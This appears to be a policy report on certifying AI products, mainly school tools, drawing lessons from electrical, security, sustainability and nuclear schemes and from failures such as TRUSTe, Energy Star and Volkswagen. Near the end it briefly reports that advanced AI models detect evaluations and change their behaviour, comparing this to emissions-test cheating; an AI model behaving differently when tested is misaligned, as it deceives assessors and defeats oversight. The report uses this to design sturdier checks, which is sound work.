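To protect emotional and social development, products should avoid phrases such as "I think", human-like names and characters, and attempts to form personal relationships. Role-play is acceptable if it is brief and has a teaching purpose, as in language practice. Products should also remind pupils that AI cannot replace human relationships, record how long each pupil uses them, and set time limits that pupils cannot bypass. They should report signs of emotional dependence to the school's safeguarding lead, the person responsible for child protection. An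 assessor could search thousands of replies for first-person statements and try to bypass the time limit. But the department does not state how long the limit should be, so a product with a six-hour limit could pass. Emotional dependence is harder to test for, because it develops over weeks and scripted conversations will not produce it.

The mental health clauses call for products to detect signs of distress, from mentions of suicide to a sudden rise in night-time use. The product should then direct the pupil to human help and, where appropriate, alert the safeguarding lead. The supplier should publish a crisis protocol and involve specialists in child mental health. An assessor could send test messages and check whether the right alert arrives, but the department sets no acceptable error rate.

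This omission matters because serious distress is uncommon. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 pupils are in serious distress, and a product detects 9 of them but also flags 5% of the others. The safeguarding lead would receive about 59 alerts, about 50 of them false. A less sensitive product would waste less of the lead's time but probably miss more children. Each supplier currently makes that choice for the schools it sells to.

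The section on manipulation covers products for teachers as well as pupils. It rules out flattery, deception, unjustified confidence, peer pressure, guilt, threats and inappropriate rewards, but allows completion badges. Products should not steer users towards paid options or mix teaching with advertising. To test for flattery, an assessor could submit good and bad essays and compare the praise. To test for unjustified confidence, the assessor could compare how sure the answers sound with how often they are right. The ban on designing interactions to prolong use is harder to test from conversations alone because it partly concerns the company's motives, so the assessor would need internal design documents and sales targets.

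Davies, in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, welcomed the additions but suspected that many tools would not yet meet them, and thought the main question was whether anyone could put them into practice. The department seems to expect disputes over interpretation. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions*, a joint project with the department, invited the public in September and October 2026 to invent products that comply, products that fail and edge cases. The department has promised to consult on a certification scheme, and assessors would need agreed examples like these to reach consistent decisions.

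### Certify outcomes, certify the process, or disclose?

*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) argues that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend heavily on context and a court has to determine them. The paper concerns the EU's AI Act, which extends the CE mark, long a sign of product safety, to AI systems that may affect people's rights. Its argument is convincing against certifying a product as "non-discriminatory", but weaker against certifying that a program's false positive rates differ between groups by less than 3 points in a stated use, provided that nobody presents the certificate as a legal finding.

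A scheme could certify measurable outcomes of that kind. Schools could then compare products directly, and a company could not earn certification through good paperwork alone. But the association would be choosing one kind of fairness for every school, regardless of how each school used the warnings. It would also be tempted to leave out harms that nobody knows how to measure.

IEEE and the media alliance mostly certify how a company makes its choices. This suits products with very different uses, and a company that has to justify its threshold in writing may notice a problem it would otherwise miss. However, two companies can make opposite choices, document them equally well and receive the same certificate. A school would learn from the certificate that the company had thought about fairness, but not what it had decided.

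*Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) proposes that standards should require minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, and leave the value judgements to local stakeholders. The maker of the early-warning program would publish PPV, FNR and FPR for each group, and each school would decide whether the figures suited its purpose. But a head teacher who receives six percentages may not know which matters.

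For contested questions, disclosure still looks like the best default, as long as an assessor confirms the figures. The assessor can do this without taking a view on fairness, and the school can see what the company chose. The scheme owner would need to explain which figure matters for which use. The owner could also set fixed limits where almost everyone agrees, such as that a tutoring program must never encourage self-harm, and add process checks for harms that no test can yet detect.

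### Are ethics certificates mainly publicity?

Companies may want an ethics certificate mainly for its effect on their reputation, and the schemes advertise this benefit. IEEE tells applicants that CertifAIEd can help them "differentiate your product" and "grow product adoption". It also says the mark demonstrates the organisation's "effort", a much weaker claim than that the product is fair. The Alliance for Audited Media gives certified publishers a seal and promotional templates. It names only those that pass, which hides the failure rate.

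The prospect of good publicity also gives companies a reason to meet the criteria, and some evidence suggests that the process can change what a company does. In September 2026, *Editor & Publisher*, a magazine about the news business, became the first publisher to earn the media certificate. The Alliance for Audited Media's *Editor & Publisher Becomes First Publisher to Achieve AAM Ethical AI Certification* (2026) quotes the editor-in-chief, Gretchen Peck, as valuing "examining how our practices really worked" and reports her saying that the review had identified areas for refinement. But this is a customer's praise in a press release, which gives no details of what changed.

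The evidence for the objection is no stronger. Promotional templates show why a company might seek a certificate for show (symbolic adoption), but not that any company has done so. The media scheme had been open for 17 months before it certified its first publisher, even though the Alliance for Audited Media had included certification in publishers' membership from April 2026. If the seal were valuable and easy to get, more publishers would probably have sought it quickly. A comparison of how well publishers label AI content before and after certification would be much better evidence, but nobody seems to have published one.

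The publicity would be more useful if it included a specific claim, such as "Auditors found labels on 97 of 100 AI-generated images." Unlike with a seal for "ethical AI," readers could check this claim, and the publisher would have something to lose if it were false.

### Who should choose the criteria?

The people who write the criteria are often not the people the criteria should protect. The media industry developed its own certificate, although the labels are for readers. The Alliance for Audited Media's *AAM in Action* calls feedback from members essential. Volunteers with backgrounds in fields such as law, computing and auditing wrote IEEE's bias criteria over 16 workshops. Their document tells companies to consult affected people directly, because companies may otherwise misjudge what matters to those people.

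The EU's AI Act requires companies to look for bias in the data behind high-risk systems, but *Standardised bias?* points out that it leaves much of the technical detail to standards bodies, which are private associations. Gornet and Maxwell note that industry is the largest group of participants in the international body ISO, which brings useful expertise but also lets companies steer the outcome. Most experts consulted for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) saw prohibitive barriers for civil society groups that want to take part, including the time required, the opaque process and the dominance of industry voices. People have also usually had to pay to read the finished standards, although in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing those that support EU law.

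In England, by contrast, a government department issued the school standards. Davies reports that many of the 2026 additions reflect what students said in public dialogues, including their idea of a "schools mode" that helps without giving the answer. Davies wants students to also help decide whether individual tools are ready for use.

Separating the choice of values from the choice of measurements would help. Pupils, parents and teachers can discuss whether a missed warning is worse than a wrong one without knowing any formula. Statisticians are better placed to choose the sample and work out how uncertain the result is. People will rarely agree on the values, so somebody with public authority has to decide and publish the reasons. A government can do that, although it may favour cheap products if it pays for the schools. Different governments will reach different answers, so a company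 that sells in several countries may have to meet a different definition of fairness in each.

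## Which schemes in other industries could AI certification copy?

IT security certification is the closest precedent for AI certification, because its assessors also test software that later changes. Other industries have better answers to some problems, such as who should vote on the criteria and how rival companies can learn from one another's mistakes.

The table compares five models. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) tests electrical products. Common Criteria, its European successor EUCC and the North American FIPS 140 programme certify the security of IT products. ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 audits examine how an organisation protects information. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), Fairtrade and LEED certify forests, farm goods and buildings against sustainability standards. American nuclear companies review one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).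 A SOC 2 audit produces an auditor's report and an INPO review produces a confidential rating, so neither leads to a certificate in the strict sense.

| Scheme | What it covers | Who writes the criteria | Who assesses | Who pays | How the criteria change | Why firms take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL | Electrical and other products | Committees of manufacturers, regulators and users | UL or another approved laboratory | Manufacturers (insurers helped at first) | Committees vote on revisions | Safety codes, insurers and shops favour or require tested products |
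| Common Criteria, EUCC | One version of an IT product | Governments and standards bodies; the applicant or a user group adds the specific claims | A laboratory, then a certification body | Developer | New editions, with years of overlap | Government buyers ask for it |
| FIPS 140 | A component that encrypts data | The US standards agency NIST, using ISO/IEC standards | A laboratory, then NIST and its Canadian partner | Developer | New editions, many years apart | US federal agencies must use validated components |
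| ISO/IEC 27001 | An organisation's security management | ISO/IEC committees | A certification body | Applicant | New editions (2005, 2013, 2022) | Customers ask for it |
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls | The American accountants' institute, AICPA | An accounting firm | Service company | AICPA updates | Business customers ask for it |
| FSC | Forests and the wood supply chain | Members with economic, social and environmental interests | Accredited certifiers | Forest owners and wood companies | Reviews and member votes | Retailers ask for it |
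| Fairtrade | Farmers' groups and traders | Fairtrade International, with producers as members | Mainly its own certifier, FLOCERT | Farmers' groups and traders | Reviews with public consultation | Minimum prices, extra payments and shoppers' demand |
| LEED | Buildings | The US Green Building Council | Its sister organisation, GBCI | Owner or developer | New versions every few years | Tenants, reputation and public incentives |
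| INPO | The running of nuclear plants | INPO, with its members | INPO staff and visitors from other plants | Member companies | Lessons from incidents | Peer pressure, insurance and fear of another accident |

### Electrical testing that began with fire insurers

In 1893 an engineer, William Henry Merrill, inspected the electrical installations at the Chicago World's Fair, where about 160,000 bulbs lit the grounds. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* records that the fair ran without a major electrical fire. The next year Merrill opened a laboratory with two employees, $350 of equipment and modest support from two regional insurers' organisations. The encyclopedia entry *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* names them as the Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association.

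The insurers had good reason to want accurate tests. If the laboratory passed a dangerous lamp and a building burned down, they had to pay the claim. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, so the laboratory's customer is a company that wants to pass. An AI scheme could recreate some of the original incentive if the companies that insure schools or hospitals helped fund the testing.

UL began labelling products in 1906. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* suggests that Merrill was struck by how easily companies could sell fire protection products that did not work. By 1923, more than 6 million fire extinguishers had the mark, and it now appears on more than 22 billion products a year. These figures are UL's own and don't measure how many fires the mark prevented.

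UL's inspectors also visit factories to check that current products match the tested sample. This check could be easier for an essay-marking program. The assessor could compare digital fingerprints of the software in use and the tested version, which would differ if the software had changed at all. But if the program runs on the company's own servers, the assessor needs access to them.

### Security certificates for IT products

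Governments have used Common Criteria since about 2000 to evaluate products from smart cards to operating systems. The developer first writes a "security target", which describes the product, the protections the developer claims for it and how thoroughly a laboratory should check them. The laboratory examines the documents, tests the product and looks for weaknesses. A certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue a certificate. The process takes months or even years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023).

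Because applicants define their own claims, two certificates may have little in common. A version of Windows once got a fairly high grade on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile, an assumption that does not fit the internet. Similarly, the developer of essay-marking software could ask for a certificate that covers only typed essays by fluent writers.

Common Criteria has a partial remedy in "protection profiles", which are templates of requirements for one type of product, such as smart cards or payment terminals. AI schemes should copy this. An association of examination boards could write a profile for AI essay markers that covers second-language writers, and refuse to certify any product that doesn't meet it.

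EUCC has applied since February 2025 and replaces the EU's national versions of Common Criteria. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) doesn't allow companies to assess their own products. Certificates normally last up to five years and come in two levels, "substantial" and "high", which differ in how hard the laboratory tries to break the product.

FIPS 140 covers only cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that encrypt data. NIST runs the validation programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, and NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* lists more than 1,000 active modules. US agencies must treat data encrypted by any other module as unencrypted. No law requires companies to apply, but those that don't can hardly sell encryption to the federal government.

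It is less clear how much safer these evaluations make products. Janovsky and colleagues used software to match Common Criteria certificates with a public database of security flaws. For six of the nine evaluation requirements they studied, products held to a stricter level tended to have less severe flaws. The correlations were between 0.24 and 0.35 in size, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But stricter evaluation had almost no relation to the number of flaws. The study left out smart cards, whose makers rarely use the database, and it can't show that evaluation caused the difference in severity.

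Certificates can also help people trace a fault that many products share. In 2017 researchers found that a software library on chips made by Infineon generated weak encryption keys. The chips were in certified products, including Estonia's identity cards. A warning sent to EU governments that June named two products another company had made with Infineon chips, but it did not name Infineon. Estonia's government learned only in September that its cards were affected, shortly before local elections in which people could use them to vote online.

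Janovsky and colleagues later followed the references between certificates, starting from the two named products. They found more than a hundred related certificates, but not Estonia's, because its cards used a different chip with the same library. AI certification has the same problem, since many products are built on a few companies' models. Every AI certificate should therefore name the underlying model and its version in a searchable register. If someone finds that a model is biased against second-language writers, the scheme owner can identify every essay-marking product that uses it.

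### The patching problem

A security certificate applies only to the version that the laboratory tested. NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016) explains that if a developer fixes a flaw, the repaired version has no validation, while the old one keeps its validation.

Suppose a flaw becomes public on 1 March, the developer releases a patch on 8 March, and the patched version receives its certificate on 1 September. For almost six months, a buyer who insists on a certified version has to use the unpatched one, which attackers know how to break.

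NIST strongly recommends that agencies install the patch first and have a laboratory test it quickly afterwards, but lets each agency decide. It also has a faster procedure for reviewing such updates. On its 2026 price list, NIST charges $2,500 to review a fix for a published flaw and $16,000 to $19,000 for a new module, in addition to what the laboratory charges.

Common Criteria and EUCC have rules, called "assurance continuity", for extending a certificate to a modified product. The developer writes an impact analysis that describes each change and its likely effect on security. If the certification body agrees that a change is minor, it adds a maintenance report to the existing certificate. If the change is major, the laboratory evaluates the product again, reusing earlier results where they still apply.

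*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) defines a major change as one that may adversely affect the assurance the certificate gives. Several minor changes can add up to a major one. The regulation also lists repairing an exploitable flaw as a major change, so the most urgent updates would normally have to go through the slower process.

EUCC therefore lets a developer have its patching procedure certified along with the product. The laboratory checks how the company develops and releases patches, and whether the update mechanism works. The developer can then install patches of three kinds, as long as it notifies the certifier or laboratory within five working days:

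- If the patch affects only functions outside the certified part of the product, the developer reports it and the certificate stays the same.
- If the patch is a minor change of a type agreed in advance, the laboratory reviews it and the certifier updates the certificate.
- If the patch fixes a confirmed flaw with critical effects, the developer can release it immediately while the laboratory re-evaluates the product.

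The third rule would suit AI well. A company that discovered its essay-marking system was marking second-language writers too low could fix the fault the same day, and the public register could show the new version as "repaired, test pending".

The distinction between minor and major changes will be harder to copy. A security patch often changes a few lines of code, and an engineer can usually work out which functions they affect, but retraining a model to correct one fault can alter its answers to anything. Repeating the whole test may be much cheaper for AI, though, because a program can mark 2,000 stored essays overnight.

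Assurance continuity can also hide problems. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 maintenance updates for products in which someone had found a flaw after certification. In one case, the developer left a vulnerable feature in the product and changed the instructions so that the feature would stay switched off. Another update, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were public before the product was certified. Several developers argued that a flaw lay outside the certified part of the product, but gave their reasons only in a confidential impact analysis. An AI scheme should publish at least a summary of that analysis.

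### When the criteria themselves go out of date

The standard may change even if the product does not. The US Secretary of Commerce approved the current edition, FIPS 140-3, in March 2019. The new edition made few major technical changes, but according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, certificates under the previous edition were still due to leave the active list in September 2026, seven and a half years later.

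The long transition was still too short for some companies. In July 2026, FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, counted 285 modules under review and 234 in laboratory testing. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the full cost of FIPS 140-3 certification at more than $200,000 in some cases, and the time at 18 to 30 months. FedRAMP told cloud companies whose new module was still awaiting certification that they could keep the outdated certified one or move early to the uncertified one, but should record either choice as a risk.

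Delays also affect products that contain a certified component. A maker of voting machines could choose a cryptographic module with a valid certificate, only for the certificate to expire while the machine was still being tested. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules* (2026) allows case-by-case exceptions for machines submitted before 2027, because replacing a module halfway through certification is slow and expensive.

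Such transitions would be easier in AI if certifiers copied two labels from NIST's register. Agencies can keep "historical" modules in existing systems but must stop using "revoked" ones. With the same labels, a school could tell an essay-marking tool that passed last year's test from one that assessors have found to be unsafe.

### Auditing an organisation's controls

Organisations can be certified to ISO/IEC 27001 if they manage information security systematically. The organisation decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks and selects controls, such as encrypting laptops or removing former employees' access. In a "statement of applicability", it lists the controls it has chosen and its reasons for leaving others out. An auditor from a certification body checks whether the system works as described. Certificates last three years, with surveillance audits in between.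 Cihon and colleagues suggested the standard as a model for certifying how companies develop AI, and ISO/IEC 42001 has since followed much the same pattern.

*SECure* (2020), a proposal for a social and environmental certificate for AI, notes that companies display the certification mark widely, but the public cannot easily get the statement of applicability. It proposes building the statement into the certificate. This would cost almost nothing, and a school could see immediately whether a supplier's certificate covered the team that makes the essay marker or only the supplier's head office.

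In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines the controls of a company that handles other businesses' data. A type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically between three months and a year, and it lists the auditor's tests and any failures.

The type 2 approach is worth copying for human oversight of AI. Suppose a school requires a teacher to review every mark the program gives. An auditor would learn little from reading the rule, but might find from six months of records that teachers approved 99.8% of marks, most of them within five seconds. This would suggest that few marks were really reviewed. However, a control audit can't give as clear a yes or no on whether a teacher really considered a mark as it can on whether a former employee still has access.

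Independent security reports known as SOC 2 became common without a law requiring them. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) explains that large companies began to require the reports from their suppliers, who then required them from their own suppliers, and it predicts that AI certification will spread in the same way. The paper comes from the Digital Trust Council, which promotes certification, and it has no figures on how quickly SOC 2 grew. The argument is still plausible where the buyer is large, such as a national health service. A single school has little power over a software company, so schools would probably have to buy together.

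### What sustainability labels can teach

Shoppers can't tell from a plank how a company managed the forest it came from. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, certifies the forest and then each company that processes or trades the wood, in what it calls a "chain of custody". AI developers could use a similar chain to document where their training data came from and whether people had agreed to its use. But wood can be checked by quantity, because a sawmill can't honestly sell more certified wood than it bought. Anyone can copy a dataset and mix it with others without creating a discrepancy of that kind, so an AI chain would depend much more on access to the developer's records.

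The FSC's voting system is easier to transfer. Its members belong to an economic, a social or an environmental chamber, and each chamber has a third of the votes. Timber companies therefore can't set the criteria alone, however many of them join. Fairtrade gives half of the votes in its general assembly to the farmers its label is meant to help. A scheme for AI in schools could give a third of the votes to suppliers, a third to teachers, and a third to pupils and parents, though it would have to pay some representatives for their time.

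LEED shows how to certify many qualities at once. A building can earn up to 110 points in areas such as energy, water and materials. It needs 40 points for basic certification, 50 for silver, 60 for gold and 80 for platinum. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want AI certificates to have levels too, so that a product with good safety but little long-term evidence could start at the lowest level and its maker would have a reason to improve it.

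However, a points system lets a strength in one area compensate for a weakness in another. Excellent privacy should not make up for biased marking in an AI essay marker. LEED limits this problem by setting prerequisites that earn no points, and an AI scheme should set similar prerequisites to address serious harms. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a comparison of 11 schemes for the UK's communications regulator, also warns that the lowest level of a tiered scheme may be inadequate.

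### Peer review among nuclear operators

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced employees from other plants spends around two weeks at each site. They watch people work in the control room and during maintenance, compare what they see with INPO's criteria and report to the company's chief executive. INPO also rates the plant and circulates lessons from incidents across the industry.

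Companies take part because one operator's accident can damage them all. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and the industry's mutual insurer takes the ratings into account. INPO does not publish the ratings, which makes it easier for employees to be candid but means the public can't use them to judge a plant. The government regulator inspects plants itself and can shut them down.

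The closest match in AI to INPO's nuclear operators is the small group of companies that build the most capable models. They have the expertise to examine one another's safety work, and a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all of them. But they compete for the same customers, so they would be showing their methods to rivals, whereas many American nuclear plants belonged to regional monopolies when INPO began. Competition law might also restrict what they could share.

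Peer review may work better among the users of AI. School authorities do not compete much and have few trade secrets. A team from three of them could spend a week in a fourth, watching how teachers use essay-marking software and asking who handles complaints. Peer review is less likely to work among the hundreds of small companies that might sell such software, because most would not suffer much if another failed.

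### Lessons from the UK government's study

From its interviews with experts in other fields, CDEI also concluded that effective schemes are transparent, adaptable and interoperable.

CDEI used "transparency" to mean that a scheme explains its goals, how it carries out assessments and what the results mean, in a form people can use. This does not require publishing everything, but it conflicts to some extent with keeping costs down for applicants. Well-established schemes do not always meet this standard. For example, impact analyses in Common Criteria are hidden, and INPO's ratings are confidential.

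Adaptability means that auditors tell companies where to improve, scheme owners update their measures, and new schemes can replace poor ones. Schemes adapt more easily when they state requirements as results, as aviation regulators increasingly do. PUBLIC likewise favours principles over detailed rules for new technologies. It also found that schemes with outside assessors were less adaptable than those that include self-assessment. PUBLIC based its advice on seven weeks of desk research, and neither study measured whether adaptable schemes prevented more harm.

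Too much flexibility risks what CDEI called a "race to the bottom", in which certifiers can attract customers by being lenient, and poor certificates damage trust in the good ones. CDEI's remedies include complaints procedures and removing certifiers that perform badly, while keeping entry requirements low enough for new firms with better methods. It also noted that the more detailed a certificate is, the sooner it may need to expire. For AI, this favours detailed, short-lived certificates, provided that the tests are cheap to repeat.

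Interoperable schemes accept one another's results, as aviation has done through international safety standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) offers another precedent in NanoDefine, a European project on how to tell whether a substance counts as a nanomaterial. The project built verification methods into the standards and developed tools to help people apply them. The comparison is limited because laboratories in two countries can agree on the size of a particle while their governments disagree about what makes an AI essay marker fair. Countries could still accept one another's measurements and set their own pass marks.

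The study has had some influence on policy. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) reported that in September 2025 the government set out three possible ways to assure the quality of AI assessors, including certification.

### What older schemes have that AI lacks

Electrical laboratories can use the same test for decades, such as setting fire to a type of cable, because a cable does not react to being tested. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that advanced AI models increasingly detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Test questions can also end up in a model's training data, which inflates later scores. An assessor can write new, secret questions each year, but then has to show that each year's test is as hard as the last.

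Older schemes often deal with **clear physical failures** such as house fires, which investigators can often trace to a cause. Harm from AI can be harder to notice. For example, a pupil who gets a C instead of a B from a biased program may never suspect anything. The difference is smaller for self-driving cars, because crashes leave evidence and many countries already require type approval, an official check of a vehicle's design before sale.

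Insurers also have **loss data**, which can show whether certification works if there are enough claims. Suppose, using invented figures, that an insurer covers 500,000 homes with a certified heater and 500,000 with an uncertified one, and pays for 25 fires in the first group and 50 in the second. Chance is an unlikely explanation for that difference. Now suppose it covers 400 schools with a certified essay marker and 400 with an uncertified one, and receives two claims from the first group and four from the second. The certified schools also have half as many claims, but a difference of two claims could easily be due to chance.

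AI lacks good incident records as well as claims. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that the US has no standard, compulsory way to report AI failures, and that the voluntary AI Incident Database lacks the authority and coverage to replace one. A sector-wide scheme could start its own records by making reports a condition of certification. For essay-marking programs, the association could ask every school to have teachers re-mark 50 randomly chosen essays a year without seeing the program's marks. With 400 schools, it would have 20,000 comparisons after the first year, enough to detect fairly small differences between groups of pupils.

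## Why do certificates turn out to be false or useless?

A certificate is false if its holder does not meet the criteria, and useless if meeting them does no good. The best-documented false certificates come from schemes in which the assessor depended on the applicant for income, evidence or both.

Cihon and colleagues call a false certificate symbol-substance decoupling, because the symbol (the certificate) does not match the substance (the product). The term also covers the opposite error, in which an assessor refuses to certify a product that meets the criteria. In means-ends decoupling, certificate holders meet the criteria, but doing so does not achieve the scheme's purpose.

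Suppose a scheme for essay-marking software requires companies to train their programs on essays from every region of the country. If a company gets a certificate after using essays from only one city, the certificate is false, and a stricter assessor could have prevented it. But a company could use essays from every region and still produce a program that marks second-language writers too low. Its certificate would be true but of no use to those pupils, and a stricter assessor could not prevent this because the company met the requirement.

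### Assessors who depend on the companies they assess

The strongest evidence on assessors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to choose and pay a private firm to audit their air and water pollution each year and report to the state regulator. These audits do not lead to a certificate, but the auditor has the same conflict of interest as any certifier whose customer wants to pass.

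*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial run with the regulator. The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions, and about half of them kept the existing system. To check the auditors' honesty, independent engineering colleges repeated their measurements at the same places soon afterwards.

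At plants under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of readings for particles in boiler smoke were over the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors reported 73% of readings as just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% for the colleges. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

Many auditors probably never took the measurements, since plants under the existing system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Yet the rules looked strict, because auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their right to work for filing false reports. Rotating auditors, a popular remedy for cosy relationships, does little if a plant can replace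 one lenient auditor with another.

The researchers made four changes for the other plants. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. The colleges rechecked a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with the more accurate half of auditors receiving 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

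False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from hiring more honest auditors. These plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest sites. Owners had reason to take an honest report seriously, because about one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity as a penalty in the year before the trial.

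The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The new system did not end false reporting. Its auditors still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, while only 14% of the colleges' readings fell there.

### Seals that attract the wrong applicants

Bad applicants can want a certificate more than good ones do. The American company TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites displayed to reassure visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared sites that held the seal in January 2006 with about half a million other popular sites, using safety ratings from the company SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads to check for spyware.

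Of the 924 sites with the seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. A visitor who saw the seal should therefore have trusted the site slightly less.

A seal can be more common on dishonest sites than on honest ones even if the assessor is better than chance at spotting dishonest sites. Suppose 1% of honest sites apply for a seal, but 5% of dishonest sites do, because they have more to gain from appearing trustworthy. The assessor accepts every honest applicant and rejects half of the dishonest ones. The seal then appears on 1% of honest sites and 2.5% of dishonest sites. As with the arithmetic of false certificates, the result depends on who applies as well as on the assessor's accuracy.

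TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to change something first. But a scheme can reject some applicants and require changes from the rest, and still certify a worse group than average, as the example shows. TRUSTe was also slow to act after issuing a seal. Edelman cites a company fact sheet that reported only two withdrawals in ten years. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change its practices.

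Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A bigger problem is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe's criteria did not cover. One certified site offered "free" gifts, and registering led to 485 emails a week. Its privacy policy allowed it to share addresses, and TRUSTe set no limit on email. The site's seal may have been accurate, in which case the failure was means-ends decoupling.

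Later evidence suggested that some certificates were also false. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2015), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing.

BBBOnLine, a stricter competitor of TRUSTe, did better on accuracy but worse as a business. It required sites to meet about three dozen privacy rules and have a good record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites in Edelman's data were untrustworthy, although the numbers are too small to be sure its sites were better than average. It had issued 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, while TRUSTe had more than 1,500 certified sites in 2006. BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new applicants.

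### Assessors who see only what the applicant shows them

An assessor with no conflict of interest can still issue false certificates by taking the applicant's word. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, published the results of an undercover test of Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products.

GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes how investigators set up four fake companies and applied for the Energy Star label for 20 products that did not exist. They got it for 15, including a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Energy Star approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It rejected two products and had not answered about the other three when the investigation ended. Real businesses contacted two of the fake companies to buy their products.

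Energy Star required independent verification for only 4 of the 20 products. In one case, GAO got past the check by certifying that the product met a safety standard. The check worked in the two cases where Energy Star chose the firm that did it. Two cases prove little by themselves, but they fit the findings from Gujarat. Officials said that tests of products already in shops were a further safeguard, but GAO did not examine those tests. Graham's *Energy Star Approval Gets Tougher* reports that the agencies later made approval harder.

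The law required the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) to have a certifier for its breast implants. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing firm, to check that it met EU rules. It then filled implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. Langenbucher (2026) reports in *AI Gatekeepers* that a patient who sued TÜV argued that it had made no unannounced inspections, and that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

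In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law then in force did not generally require certifiers to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. TÜV could therefore follow the required procedure and still certify a dangerous product. The EU has since required surprise visits.

Boeing's own employees approved much of the 737 MAX on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who know the design better than any outsider and save the agency from hiring thousands of engineers. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, but some of the FAA officials who needed to know did not learn of the change.

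Faulty sensor readings set off Boeing's MCAS software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had made deceptive statements about the software to the FAA group responsible for training requirements.

Some of the 737 MAX's problems lay in the certification criteria. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and correct it within seconds, which accepted practice allowed. An independent assessor who made the same assumption might have passed the aircraft too. Like the FAA, AI certifiers are likely to be tempted to delegate work to the developers, who usually understand their model best. If they do, somebody outside the company should at least choose the tests and be told about every later change.

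### Products that recognise the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests that laboratories had carried out correctly. The cars' software checked for signs of an official test, such as wheels that turned while the steering wheel stayed still. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

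Volkswagen could easily cheat the laboratory emissions test because it was always the same and the company knew every detail. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The certificates were false because US law banned software that cheated the test. But many other manufacturers' diesel cars in Europe also polluted far more on the road than in the laboratory, which suggests that the official test was a poor guide to air quality even without Volkswagen's software. The EU added road tests in 2017.

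As early as 2010, GAO noted that appliance makers could use computer controls to manipulate energy tests. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe advanced AI models that behave differently when they recognise an evaluation. This is similar, except that nobody programmed the models to do it.

The AI equivalent of a road test is to sample the system's behaviour in normal use. An assessor could compare the marks an essay-marking program gives in a formal test with those it gives to similar essays that teachers submit during term. A large difference would be a warning sign, whether it came from fraud, a change in the program or a model that detected the test.

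### When holders meet the criteria and little changes

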